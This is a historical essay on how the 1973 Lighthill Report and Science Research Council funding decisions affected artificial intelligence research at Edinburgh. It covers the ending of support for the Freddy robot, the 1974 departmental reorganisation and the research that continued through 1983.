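# Edinburgh Artificial Intelligence After the Lighthill Report: Funding Cuts and Reorganization, 1973 to 1983

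## Edinburgh's AI groups and their funder before the cuts

The Lighthill Report was a critical survey of artificial intelligence (AI) that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote in 1972 for Britain's Science Research Council (SRC), the public body that funded most British university science. The council published it in 1973. It then withdrew support from the robot research at the University of Edinburgh, home of the country's longest-established AI group, and in 1974 the university merged most of its AI groups into one department. British AI did not receive large sums of public money again until the Alvey programme of 1983, and later writers have called the intervening years an "AI winter". Participants and historians disagree about how much of this the report caused. Before Lighthill began, Edinburgh's AI researchers already had different ideas of what AI was for, their leaders were on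 bad terms, and they depended heavily on one council's grants.

### From a flat to a School

Donald Michie started the first group in 1963, in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square, while he was Reader in Surgical Science at the university. During the war he had served in Max Newman's code-breaking group at Bletchley Park. According to Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), he learned about computing there and came to believe that people could build machines that think and learn. He had little access to a digital computer at first, so he built a learning machine out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box represented one state of the game, and the result of each game changed the machine's later choice of moves. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, by Williams, Galanos and Yang, describes it as a very early example of reinforcement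 learning, in which a program improves through reward and penalty.

The university made the group its Experimental Programming Unit in January 1965, with Michie as director. In October 1966 it created a larger Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. By then Michie had persuaded two Cambridge scientists, Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, to give up a plan for a brain research institute and join him. Gregory called his group the Bionics Research Laboratory and Longuet-Higgins called his the Theoretical Section. Michie mainly wanted design principles for intelligent robots, while the other two hoped computer models would show how human minds work.

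Robin Popplestone and Rod Burstall designed POP-2, a programming language that British AI researchers and teachers used for years. They ran it on the second multi-access interactive computing system to open in the UK. From 1969, both were on the team that built Freddy, a series of robots that combined cameras, a mechanical hand and a computer.

When Gregory left in 1970, the university turned the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence, a federation under a steering committee. The three existing groups received departmental status. Bernard Meltzer's Metamathematics Unit, which had been working on automated reasoning elsewhere in the same faculty, joined them as the fourth group.

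| Part of the School, 1970 | Leader | Earlier name | What the group wanted from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Machine Intelligence | Donald Michie | Experimental Programming Unit | Design principles for intelligent machines, with robots as the test |
| Theoretical Psychology Unit | Christopher Longuet-Higgins | Theoretical Section | Exact, testable theories of human thought and language |
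| Bionics Research Laboratory | Jim Howe, after Gregory | Same name | Models of perception and cognition; under Howe, also of how children learn |
| Department of Computational Logic | Bernard Meltzer | Metamathematics Unit | Programs that prove theorems |

Meltzer's group deserves more attention than accounts centred on the robot give it. Its members included Robert Kowalski, Robert Boyer, J. Strother Moore, Patrick Hayes, Gordon Plotkin and Alan Bundy. In 1971 Kowalski and a colleague published a method of logical inference, and a restricted form of it later became the basis of the programming language Prolog.

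### One main paymaster

A large SRC grant held jointly by Michie, Longuet-Higgins and Gregory paid for the 1966 department. Howe calls the council the School's main sponsor. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his review of Lighthill's survey, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy describes the council as the main funder of scientific research in British universities. Researchers applied for grants, specialist committees made recommendations on the applications, and the council and its boards set policy. AI fitted this system badly because it was split between two boards. The Engineering Board funded it as part of computer science, according to the overview in the online edition of Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*, while work closer to the study of brains and minds came under the Science Board, with biology.

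American laboratories could also draw on military money. Several British researchers told Lighthill that they wanted to keep their own field civilian, which left them without that alternative. In 1969 Michie and Howe founded a company, Conversational Software Ltd, to sell POP-2, but demand was too low to cover its development costs.

The Edinburgh groups taught only masters and doctoral students, so they could not point to an undergraduate teaching load as a reason for the university to keep them if the grants stopped. The sociologist James Fleck, quoted in Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), wrote that the concentration of talent, the publicity and above all the predominance of research over teaching drew hostility from colleagues in other departments who had heavy teaching duties. If the SRC lost confidence in AI, the School would have few allies in the university and no other funder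 of the same size.

Edinburgh was also pressing for a DEC System 10, the American computer on which most US researchers worked. Michie's main argument was that without the machine, British groups could not run the programs that the big American laboratories were accumulating.

### The quarrels

Howe dates the trouble to the start of the collaboration. He describes "significant intellectual disagreements about the nature and aims" of AI research and growing disharmony among the founders. Gregory resigned in 1970 and went to Bristol. The new School was supposed to reduce the conflict by giving each leader his own area under a common committee, but by Howe's account it failed.

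It is hard to say how much of this was personal and how much intellectual, but the intellectual part is on record. In his 1973 article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie gave the goal of AI as a systematic theory of intelligent processes wherever they occur, in machines or in animals. Longuet-Higgins wrote in his reply to Lighthill that the main justification for the subject was what it could reveal about human thought, and he doubted that robotics was defensible as technology. Style probably mattered too. Fleck describes Michie as running large team projects in a "swashbuckling" way, with industrial uses in mind.

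The SRC found out about the discord. Howe does not explain how, but the council almost certainly noticed when a man who held its grant jointly with two others resigned. Howe says the council invited Lighthill to review the field because of the discord. Lighthill gave a different reason. In Lighthill (1972), *Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that applications for AI money had grown so much in volume and variety that the council needed a general view of the field. The two accounts are compatible. Howe was writing more than thirty years later, but he had led one of the four groups. Lighthill was writing for publication and was unlikely to discuss a university's quarrels there. In a 1982 letter, which Agar found in Lighthill's papers, he did blame the difficulties at Edinburgh for the departures of both Gregory and Longuet-Higgins.

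### The commission

Brian Flowers, the physicist who chaired the SRC, wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971. By Lighthill's account, Flowers wanted a report from someone outside AI with broad experience of interdisciplinary research. Agar concludes that the council gave early direction to a report it presented as independent. He also argues that Lighthill brought to it a career-long conviction that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge and had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment. He claimed no expertise in AI and called the result of two months of reading and discussion a "highly personal view". He later estimated his expenses at 39 full days at £12.60 a day.

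Lighthill heard from people at Edinburgh. His list of about fifty names includes Michie, Longuet-Higgins, Meltzer, Howe and Gregory, as well as Michael Swann, the university's principal. In February 1972 he wrote to Michie and, two days later, to Professor Alan Cook. Cook was about to leave Edinburgh for Cambridge, and Agar suspects he could speak frankly. Michie complained that Lighthill had only read the work of the leading Americans on the list, including McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, and had never asked for their opinions.

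### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A, for "Advanced Automation", covered work on replacing people with machines at particular tasks, such as reading print, assembling products or proving theorems. He thought this work should be judged like any other engineering, by whether it beat conventional methods. Category C, for "Computer-based" study of the central nervous system, covered work on modelling how brains and minds work and comparing the models with experimental data. Lighthill found some respectable achievements in both categories, though fewer than the researchers had hoped for.

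Category B stands for both "Bridge" and "Building Robots". Lighthill defined a robot as a device that mimics some human functions without seeking to replace people in any useful activity. Robots in this sense are not automation (category A), because they replace nobody, and they are not biology (category C) unless someone compares them with data on the nervous system. Robot research could then be justified only by what it contributed to A and C, and Lighthill judged that it contributed too little. He also put chess programs in category B, along with programs that solved puzzles or moved imaginary blocks about a table.

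Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion". A program that searches for a solution by trying every option faces *n*<sup>*r*</sup> paths if it has *n* choices at each of *r* steps. Ten choices over six steps give a million paths, and over twelve steps a million million. Faster computers therefore help very little. A heuristic, a rule of thumb that directs the search to likely places, does help, but Lighthill pointed out that people supply the heuristics from their own knowledge of the problem. Programs succeeded in narrow domains that their programmers understood in detail, and the general-purpose intelligence sought in category B seemed to him "as remote as ever". He was harsher still about robots with eyes and hands, and wrote that reports from all the world's centres were "disenchanting".

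Freddy is hard to place in this scheme. Lighthill put the automated assembly of whole products in category A, thought it one of the most promising areas there, and predicted that robots for engineering assembly would end up in that category. Freddy II could assemble wooden toys from a heap of parts, which took the same kind of skill but met no factory's needs. Michie pointed out the scheme's weakness, that a robot packing parcels counted as category A while a program playing chess counted as category B. Freddy II reached this stage only in 1973, after Lighthill had finished writing. He removed all his specific comments on British research before publication, so it is unclear from the published text what he thought of the Edinburgh robot. Michie asked why, if the criticism applied to British robotics, Lighthill had not said so plainly, and why he had not asked to see the experimental work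 when he visited Edinburgh.

Two passages in Lighthill's report applied to Edinburgh, whether or not he had it in mind. He wrote that if only categories A and C existed, they would warrant "completely separate treatment in respect of research support, departmental organisation, etc." Edinburgh had put the two together. He also predicted, to the body that decided the funding, that category B would lose prestige and eventually funding if it kept failing. Agar notes that Michie had himself drawn the field as a dumbbell in a report for the SRC published in 1965, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. Agar thinks the two pictures are so alike that Lighthill must have taken his, directly or indirectly, from Michie's.

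The council printed the survey with four replies. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that B should stand for "Basic" research, on which A and C both depended, and Michie agreed with him. Roger Needham of Cambridge sided with Lighthill, as did Longuet-Higgins for the most part. In June 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution between Lighthill and his critics Michie, Gregory and McCarthy.

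### Which date is the right one

Writers give several dates for the report, most of which match a real stage in its writing or publication. Agar says Lighthill submitted it in March 1972, citing a letter to Flowers dated the 23rd. The printed text is dated July 1972 and mentions cuts for publication, so the July version is probably a revision of what Flowers received in the spring. Sutherland's reply followed in August. Howe says only that the report was published "early in 1973". The Computer History Museum catalogues the volume as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Artificial intelligence*, and gives April. That month is consistent with Michie's reply in the volume, which refers readers to his article in *Nature* of 23 February 1973. The council therefore had Lighthill's judgment about a year before the public did.

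### The council's other advice

In June 1972, between Lighthill's submission and his revised text, the SRC's computing specialists gave contrary advice in the *Policy and Programme Review of Research and Training in Computing Science*. Its appendix was a report by a long-range research panel of computer professionals. The panel recommended special encouragement for the machine-oriented side of AI, roughly Lighthill's A and B together. Under "machine intelligence" it listed computational logic, the analysis of real scenes, picture processing, ways for computers to acquire organised information and interpret descriptions, and the use of the robot as an analytical tool, which was the activity Lighthill found hardest to justify.

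Lighthill knew of the review. He made no costed recommendations, and wrote that he expected the council's normal boards and committees to make the detailed decisions, with this review among the documents that might influence them. Formally, at least, his survey was only one of several sources of advice.

Edinburgh's researchers also disagreed about the panel's advice. In the volume by Lighthill and colleagues, Longuet-Higgins ridiculed the panel for grouping its topics together merely because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought or perception. By that test, he wrote, analytical chemistry might qualify too. Michie welcomed the recommendation but conceded that some people were reluctant to recommend spending much on the field because they did not understand its aims.

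## How the Science Research Council withdrew support from the Freddy robot

By the summer of 1972 Lighthill had advised the SRC that he saw little reason to pay for robot research, while the council's own computing specialists wanted to encourage it. The council was probably inclined towards Lighthill's view from the start. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was already concerned by the early 1970s that British AI was not delivering the results that researchers had promised.

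### Who read the report in 1972

In the spring of 1972, soon after he received the report, Flowers planned a small discussion group, which he would chair. According to Agar, the other members were Lighthill, the computer scientists Roger Needham and R. A. Brooker, and three people who studied minds and brains: Donald Broadbent, Stuart Sutherland and G. S. Brindley. Lighthill would therefore help to judge his own report, and Needham, Brooker, Broadbent and Sutherland had advised him while he was writing it. Nobody in the group came from Edinburgh. The membership also followed Lighthill's categories, with computing specialists for A and psychologists and physiologists for C, but it included no robot builder for B. Flowers did include a critic, Sutherland, who disagreed with Lighthill about category B and whose objections the council later printed.

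Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, recalled that the report circulated informally among government departments and agencies. Michie had read it by August 1972, when he wrote a response called "On first looking into Lighthill's 'Artificial Intelligence'". He also obtained the first 35 pages of an internal submission that Flowers had made to the SRC, which Agar found in Michie's papers. A correspondent known only as "J" had sent Michie the pages after getting a copy from Freddy Lines, who had probably worked at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, as Lighthill had.

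### Did the report go to the Council?

In his 1990 article Michie argued that the procedure was irregular. He denied that the SRC had commissioned Lighthill's report, because its governing Council had already commissioned, endorsed and published the computing specialists' review. Citing Flowers's preface to the published volume, he wrote that Flowers had asked for the report on a personal basis after reading the review in draft. By Michie's account, the preface also mentions that the SRC discussed the report in 1972. But he wrote that nobody referred the report to the Council, so the SRC formally remained committed to the review and to more support for machine intelligence.

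Some of this is wrong. Flowers asked for the report nine months before the review came out, so the Council cannot have published the review first, although he may well have seen an early draft. Lighthill also named Council members among the lay readers he hoped to help, and the leaked pages show that Flowers submitted a long paper to the SRC, presumably on the same subject. Sir Eric Eastwood, Michie's own example of a dissenter, sat on the Council and almost certainly knew about the report, since he disagreed with it.

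The Council may never have voted to replace the review with Lighthill's advice. Michie cites no minutes, and the leaked submission does not settle the matter, since a chairman can show members a paper without asking them for a decision. Whether the Council voted made little difference to Edinburgh. By Michie's account, the review was "heading for implementation" when the SRC hurriedly set it aside.

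### No board for category B

The SRC could already support categories A and C separately, as Lighthill's argument implied it should. The Engineering Board's Computing Science Committee could judge automation projects by engineering standards, and the Science Board's Biological Sciences Committee could judge models of memory or vision against experimental data. A robot that had no practical use and did not help explain how any animal works would fail both tests. Category B probably lost its sponsor because each board kept to its own field, not because of a single order to abolish it.

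Michie called the result a "shotgun divorce". He wrote that officials felt able to support research on machines or on brains, but not work that joined the two. In a 1986 interview that Michie quotes, Lighthill described his mission as "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists, so that each group could work on what its own field needed.

Michie replied that British AI had employed no neurobiologists at the time, and that Freddy had depended on psychologists. Harry Barrow, who was central to the project, had trained as a psychologist, and Jim Howe and Stephen Salter had come from the Cambridge psychology department. Michie also credited Richard Gregory with the idea behind the robot, that the cheapest store of information about the world is the world itself. Agar thinks the saying probably goes back to a 1968 memo by the American computer scientist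 Edward Feigenbaum, who was quoting a view held at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. The Edinburgh group acted on the idea when, as Ambler (2009) recalls in *Robot memories*, they decided after some experiments with simulation that it would be easier to build a robot and let it use the real world.

### What Freddy II could do

The first Freddy, built in 1969, was a camera mounted above a mirror. It stood on a platform three feet across and used small wheels to move the platform beneath it. In May 1971 Salter, Barrow and Gregan Crawford put a much larger version into service, with a hand that hung from a fixed bridge over a moving table two metres square. Freddy II added palms that could tilt and force sensors in the wrists, from which the computer could work out how tightly the hand was gripping, what an object weighed and whether the hand had hit something.

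Ambler, Barrow and colleagues described the robot's most ambitious program in *A Versatile Computer-Controlled Assembly System* (1973) and published a fuller account in 1975. They wanted a machine that someone could teach a new assembly task in a few hours and then leave to work alone, except for occasionally tipping out a new heap of parts. Writing the program took about four man-years of work over one year. It filled about 50,000 words of memory, or roughly 150 kilobytes.

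To teach the program, an operator first placed each part under the overhead camera in every position in which it could rest, such as upright or on its side, and told the program what the part was. The program took several pictures and used them to describe the part's outline and any holes as chains of straight lines and arcs, each with a length and a curvature. The programmer then typed commands for the hand to pick up the part, turn it over if necessary and set it down in a standard place.

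At the start of a run, someone emptied the parts onto the table in a heap. A wide-angle camera at the side found light-coloured objects against the dark surface, and the table carried each of them under the overhead camera. The program compared the overhead image with its stored descriptions, starting with simple properties such as size, so it could reject an object as too small for a car body without examining the outline. If an object passed, the program listed the possible pairings between lines and arcs in the picture and those in the description. It then looked for the largest set of pairings that were consistent with one another, for example in the distances and angles between segments. If the camera had missed a segment, the others could still produce a match.

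Matching could have caused the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had warned about. With *n* possible pairings, there can be as many as 3<sup>*n*/3</sup> consistent sets that cannot be enlarged. Thirty pairings could give about 59,000 sets, and sixty could give about 3.5 billion. Ambler and colleagues kept the numbers small by dividing every description into levels (part, view, region, outline, segment) and matching one level at a time. The programmers had worked out these levels in advance, which supports Lighthill's point that people supply the knowledge in successful programs. But the same levels worked for any kit of parts, and the program filled in the details of each new part from its own pictures.

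The program treated anything it could not recognise as a heap. If it still lacked parts, it chose the smallest heap and looked for a piece that stuck out far enough for the hand to grip and pull. If this failed, the hand tried grabbing the heap halfway up, then at the bottom. As a last resort, it ploughed through the heap just above the table top. Poplog's *The Versatile Assembly Program*, a short recollection by Robin Popplestone, uses the word "bulldoze" for this tactic. According to the 1975 paper, the method needed a little luck but never failed if the machine had long enough.

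Once the parts were in their standard places, Freddy assembled them by touch alone. To build the car, it put a wheel in a small vice and pushed an axle into it. It turned the car body upside down, fitted the axle into it, and repeated the process with a second wheel and axle. It then held the body against a wall, pushed the last two wheels on and set the finished car on the table. To get an axle into a hole, the hand pushed, drew back and tried again a little further along a spiral path. When the axle seemed to be in, the hand moved it sideways to check. The technique could correct only small errors because a practical search covered an area about 4 mm square, in steps of 1 mm.

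Teaching Freddy half a dozen new parts took about two hours, and programming the assembly instructions took between four hours and a day. Freddy then needed an hour or two to find the parts and build a car, a ship or a set of rings on a peg, and it succeeded about nine times out of ten. It could also build both the car and the ship from one mixed heap of thirteen parts, taking up to 150 pictures. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* gives about 16 hours for this double task and attributes the slowness to limited computing power for controlling movement. National Museums Scotland repeats the figure. It is hard to reconcile with the programmers' figure of an hour or two for each toy, which is the better guide for a single kit. The 16-hour figure may come from an early run.

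Assembly was the weaker half of the system. It followed a fixed sequence and failed if the hand lost contact with a part. A programmer had to enter distances and forces as numbers, and the assembly program made no use of what the machine had learned about the shapes of the parts. Freddy also had no real three-dimensional model of objects, and its only planning was choosing a free space to put something down. A Stanford program of the same period could assemble a simple car water pump, a real industrial part, but only by repeating preprogrammed hand movements.

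Ambler and colleagues chose versatility partly to find out what a computer could add to conventional machinery and partly because it raised interesting problems for AI. Some critics therefore complained that they did not take short cuts to make the robot faster and cheaper, while others complained that they took short cuts to make the problem easier. The first complaint would be fair if Freddy was automation, and the second if it was basic science. With categories A and C funded separately, the SRC had no committee responsible for weighing both.

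### What ended in February 1973

Michie dates the "axeing" of the Freddy project to February 1973. If he is right, the council acted about two months before it published Lighthill's report and four months before the televised debate, so the public controversy cannot have caused the decision. The report itself could have, since Flowers had already had the unpublished text for almost a year.

The date comes from Michie, whose recollections were not always consistent. In 1990 he wrote, contrary to his 1973 complaint, that Lighthill did ask to see the robot but did not want the project leaders to run or explain it. Michie also does not say whether the council cancelled a current grant or refused to renew one. Refusal to renew seems more likely, because research councils usually end projects that way and because Ambler and colleagues had finished enough of the assembly program to present it that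 same year.

It is also unclear how much money Edinburgh lost. Michie gives no sum in his article, Ambler and colleagues only acknowledge the SRC's support, and the University of Edinburgh gives no figure in its history of the robot.

### Attempts to change the council's mind

Michie argued his case in public in late February 1973. *New Scientist* published "Machine intelligence in the bicycle shed" on 22 February, and *Nature* published his longer piece on the theory of intelligence the next day. He may well have written both before he knew of the decision, but they presented his view of the field to other scientists when few of them could have read Lighthill's.

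After the report came out, Nils Nilsson and ten others from SRI, Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California sent Flowers a joint letter on 16 May. Charles Rosen of SRI wrote to him on 1 June. SRI had built Shakey, a mobile robot that navigated with a television camera and bump sensors, so its researchers knew the subject well. They also had an interest in the outcome, since Lighthill's verdict on robots applied to theirs.

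According to the Centre for Scientific Archives' *FLOWERS, Brian Hilton*, Flowers agreed in 1972 to serve three more years at the SRC but almost immediately accepted the post of Rector of Imperial College, which he took up in 1973. In December a correspondent named Rutovitz tried again with a letter to Edwards, presumably Sam Edwards, the new chairman. Rutovitz gave a practical example of category B work, a "crawler" that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California was planning to send to Mars. The example was not ideal, because Lighthill had already listed exploration in hostile environments under category A.

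Eastwood's dissent could have carried more weight because he was chief scientist of the General Electric Company, the British electrical manufacturer, as well as a member of the Council. If he saw practical value in building robots, that would have been awkward for Lighthill. But Michie reports only that Eastwood disagreed, not when or why.

None of these efforts restored the project. Agar found that in January 1980 Michie prepared a paper for a House of Lords committee, drafted as a letter to *Nature*. Michie was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty.

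### Freddy after the cut

Michie lost his project, but the robot stayed in use for about seven more years. National Museums Scotland dates the development of Freddy II to 1973–1976. The start date is probably too late for the force sensors, since the assembly program already needed them in 1973. The end date suggests that Edinburgh was still improving the robot three years after the cut. Popplestone, Pat Ambler and others used the robot to study objects under a stripe of light, which allowed a program to work out a part's flat and cylindrical surfaces.

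The research council even provided some help. A DEC-10, the type of computer Edinburgh had wanted before the report, replaced the robot's old ICL machine. Ambler recalls that an Edinburgh computing centre ran it on the council's behalf. She was writing more than thirty years later and left some dates as question marks, but she had worked on the robot throughout.

The most important later work was RAPT, a programming language for assembly robots. It came directly out of the tedium of programming the toy car assembly, where someone had to specify each position of the hand in turn. In RAPT, a programmer described how the parts should fit together, for example by stating that two faces should touch or that a hole in a block should line up with the axis of a peg, and the computer worked out the positions. Each relation removes some of an object's freedom to move. A block with its hole lined up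 on a peg can still slide along the peg and turn around it, but if its lower face must also rest against the base, it can only turn. Popplestone and Ambler published the underlying method in 1975. It used algebraic equations to find the positions, and a later version reasoned directly about the geometry.

By 1980 RAPT was well developed, according to the University of Edinburgh, and the group had connected it to a program for modelling solid shapes. They later added vision. In the mid-1980s they tried to make it allow for uncertainty, such as small differences in the size of parts and errors in the robot's movements. They failed because of a combinatorial explosion, and they did not know whether the problem was unavoidably hard or whether a method requiring less computation existed.

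Freddy was out of use by then. Eric Lucey, who had filmed it building the car and the ship in 1973, filmed it again in 1980 as it carried out a benchmark assembly under RAPT. Ambler recalls that a PUMA, a commercial robot arm made by the American company Unimation, replaced Freddy the same year. The Royal Museum of Scotland acquired Freddy and put it on display.

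## How the university divided its AI research in 1974

By the time the SRC stopped paying for Freddy, the School of Artificial Intelligence was also in trouble inside the university. Its leaders were still quarrelling, and its standing had suffered from Lighthill's report, which Howe writes provoked a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics. A university may tolerate a quarrelsome group that brings in large grants and prestige, but by 1973 Edinburgh could not count on either from the School.

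The idea of a split probably predates the Lighthill report. According to the Royal Society, there was friction after Gregory left in 1970, and the university considered giving Longuet-Higgins's group a separate department. The SRC seems to have worried about the cost, which would have given it a practical interest in how Edinburgh organised AI before it read Lighthill's views.

### The Feather committee

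The University Court, Edinburgh's governing body, appointed a committee led by Norman Feather, a nuclear physicist at the university, to review AI. According to Howe, the committee consulted widely inside and outside Edinburgh and reported in 1974. It recommended that the university keep some AI research, which suggests that members had at least discussed closing it down. It also proposed large organisational changes.

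The university abolished the School and formed a single Department of Artificial Intelligence. It set up a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit for Michie's work. Longuet-Higgins chose to leave for the University of Sussex. Howe does not say whether the committee proposed the separate unit or the university negotiated it with Michie afterwards.

| Part of the School | Leader | What happened in 1974 |
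|---|---|---|
| Department of Computational Logic | Bernard Meltzer | Joined the new department, with Meltzer as its head |
| Bionics Research Laboratory | Jim Howe | Joined the new department |
| Department of Machine Intelligence | Donald Michie | Michie moved to the new unit; Burstall and the robot programmers worked in the new department |
| Theoretical Psychology Unit | Christopher Longuet-Higgins | Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex |

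Lighthill's scheme implied separating automation (category A) from the study of brains and minds (category C), but the university kept Meltzer's work on theorem proving and Howe's work on how children learn in one department. It separated Michie from the rest instead. The reorganisation therefore looks more like an attempt to end a conflict between people than an application of Lighthill's theory of the field.

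Michie soon told colleagues abroad about the change. He published a notice called "Re-organization of AI in Edinburgh" in October 1974, according to dblp's bibliography entry for *SIGART Newsletter, Volume 48*. This was the newsletter of the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional society.

The University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* gives different dates, with the School in 1973–1974 and Michie's unit in 1973–1977. Howe's dates are more likely to be right, since he led one of the School's groups from 1970 and later headed the department. The 1977 end date is especially doubtful because Michie did not take early retirement until 1982.

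### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

Meltzer was a sensible choice as head. He had built a strong research group, and the University of Edinburgh's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics* notes that he became founding editor of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1970. Howe succeeded him in 1977 and served until 1996.

The department committed to teaching undergraduates, which its predecessors had avoided and which would bring it closer to the other departments in its faculty. It started with a second-year course on computational modelling, AI2, in 1974/75, and added an introductory course, AI1, in 1978/79. The staff had no existing syllabus to copy, so they based theirs on their own research. Bundy, Burstall and two colleagues published the AI2 material as a textbook in 1978. According to the University of Edinburgh, AI2 was one of the first undergraduate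 AI courses in the world. A joint degree, Linguistics with Artificial Intelligence, followed in 1982.

The new department's best-known results came from logic, though not everyone had liked the emphasis on logic in Meltzer's group. Agar quotes a complaint, apparently from the SRC's computing panel in 1972, that Edinburgh's only postgraduate course had too much conventional mathematics and logic and missed the essence of the subject as Americans understood it.

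One of these was a fast version of Prolog. A Prolog programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by searching for a proof. For example, a rule might state that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Given a list of parents and their children, the computer can use this rule to find either a person's grandparents or their grandchildren. David Warren and his colleagues wrote a compiler that translated Prolog into the DECsystem-10 computer's own instructions. Williams and colleagues credit the compiler with opening the way to Prolog's widespread use, and Howe says Edinburgh Prolog strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, a 1980s government programme to build a new kind of computer.

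Alan Bundy and four colleagues wrote MECHO, the largest Prolog program of its time, and described it in 1979. It solved school mechanics problems stated in English or in logical notation. It had to work out what the words meant, fill in facts that a student would take for granted, build a simplified model of the situation, and then find and solve the equations. A program that tried every possible step would soon run into the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described. MECHO reduced the search by "meta-level inference", reasoning about which steps were worth taking before it took them.

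Algebra gives a simple example of the idea. Suppose a program has to solve

ln(*x* + 1) + ln(*x* − 1) = 3.

A program solving ln(*x* + 1) + ln(*x* − 1) = 3 could apply any rule of algebra to any part of the equation, and most of the results would be useless. A program that reasons at the meta-level first detects that *x* occurs twice, so it searches for a rule that brings the two occurrences closer together, and gets ln((*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)) = 3. Next it searches for a rule that reduces the number of occurrences, and gets ln(*x*² − 1) = 3. Now that *x* occurs only once, the program can undo the operations around it one by one to get *x*² − 1 = *e*³ and then *x* = √(*e*³ + 1). It rejects the negative root because the original logarithms would be undefined.

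Lighthill had singled out theorem proving as an area where the combinatorial explosion had disappointed hopes. In Bundy's work, people still supplied the knowledge of what makes an algebraic step useful, so it did not refute Lighthill, but it showed that this knowledge could be fairly general. The same few ideas about moving, combining and isolating an unknown apply to a great many equations, including ones a programmer did not have in mind.

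Howe's own group worked with schoolchildren. Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had argued that children learn by actively exploring, and had let them control a small device called a "turtle" by writing programs in the Logo language. Howe set up a laboratory in Edinburgh to investigate Papert's ideas. He and Tim O'Shea studied how Logo programming affected children's learning of several mathematical topics. In 1976 Ricky Emanuel and Sylvia Weir reported, in a study of one autistic child, that controlling the turtle had helped the child communicate through language. This was an unusual application of AI research at the time, though a single case cannot show how often it would work.

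Some of this work also led to commercial products. In 1981 a small firm, Jessop Microelectronics, took a licence to make the Edinburgh Turtle, a motorised cart that drew its path as it moved. British schools bought more than 1,000. Peter Ross and Ken Johnson rewrote Logo for microcomputers made by Research Machines, which supplied this version to schools for a decade or more.

The study of language and mind also continued after Longuet-Higgins left, partly outside the department. In 1969 he had founded the School of Epistemics, an interdisciplinary group for people interested in how minds acquire and communicate knowledge. Barry Richards, a philosopher, took it over in 1974. The department lent it staff, paid for some studentships and gave it access to computers so that it could start a doctoral programme in cognitive science.

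By 1979 the department had only four academic staff, according to Williams and colleagues, who call the period after Lighthill "a lean time". Howe also says the department had four before it grew to fifteen under the Alvey programme. The count almost certainly leaves out doctoral students and researchers on short-term grants, who did much of the work.

Lack of money was only part of the reason the department was small. In 1979 Burstall and Plotkin moved to the theory group in Edinburgh's Department of Computer Science, which suited their work on the theory of computation. If the figure of four academic staff dates from after they left, the department had about six before. A well-funded department could presumably have replaced them quickly, but this one does not seem to have grown again until Alvey money arrived.

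By then companies were asking for more help than so few people could give. In July 1983 Howe launched the Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute, a separate non-profit organisation, to do applied work for companies. The department started a master's degree in knowledge-based systems the same year.

### Michie's unit

Howe mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Unit only as a place to accommodate Michie's work and does not give its staff or budget. The unit had less standing than the department Michie had led, and most of the colleagues who had worked with him on the robot were now in a different part of the university. Lighthill later wrote that Michie had "moved to the sidelines".

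Michie turned to problems that needed less equipment than robotics, such as chess endgames. An endgame with only three or four pieces has few enough positions for a computer to work backwards from checkmate and correctly label every one as a win, a draw or a loss. The hard part is turning these labels into a short set of rules that a person could understand and use.

This led to the other subject, programs that learn rules from examples. Someone gives the program a list of chess positions, with the features of each (whether the king is in check, for instance) and the right answer. The program finds the feature that best separates the wins from the rest, divides the positions into groups by that feature, and repeats the process within each group until every group has a single answer, which produces a tree of questions. The Australian computer scientist J. R. Quinlan developed ID3, an influential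 program of this kind, after Michie set him a problem about king and rook against king and knight.

Michie thought such methods were needed because experts often cannot explain what they know. He borrowed an example from the psychologist Michael Posner. A skilled typist can type the alphabet in a few seconds, but needs several minutes to fill in the letters on a diagram of the keyboard, and makes many mistakes. An engineer who builds a program by interviewing experts will therefore miss much of their skill. Michie proposed recording experts' decisions instead and letting a program work out the rules. He and Alen Shapiro published results from chess in 1986. Shapiro's method, structured induction, divides a hard problem into smaller ones and then learns rules for each, so that people can read the result.

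These publications appeared after Michie had left Edinburgh, and he does not say how much of the research he had done there. Some of it must have started in the unit, because he had been working on chess and learning for years. He also argued that the findings supported his old case for connecting psychology and engineering, since psychologists had long known that people cannot describe their own automatic skills, but engineers had ignored them.

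Michie, who had started AI research at Edinburgh, accepted the university's offer of early retirement in 1982, after eight years in a marginal position there. The next year he co-founded the Turing Institute in Glasgow with Tim Niblett and other colleagues. The institute grew out of the Edinburgh unit and worked closely with the University of Strathclyde. It combined research with work for companies, as Michie had wanted to do in Edinburgh.

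### Who left, and where they went

Michie's strongest charge against the Lighthill report is that it drove researchers out of Britain. In 1990 he wrote that trained British researchers went overseas "because the collapse of funding forced their hands", and that the most gifted tended to leave first because they could find jobs most easily. He also wrote that most of those who lost their posts found new ones abroad.

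Harry Barrow, a British researcher who had been central to Edinburgh's Freddy robot, was working on computer vision at SRI in California by the mid-1970s. SRI had its own robot research and American military funding, and Edinburgh could no longer offer him an equivalent project.

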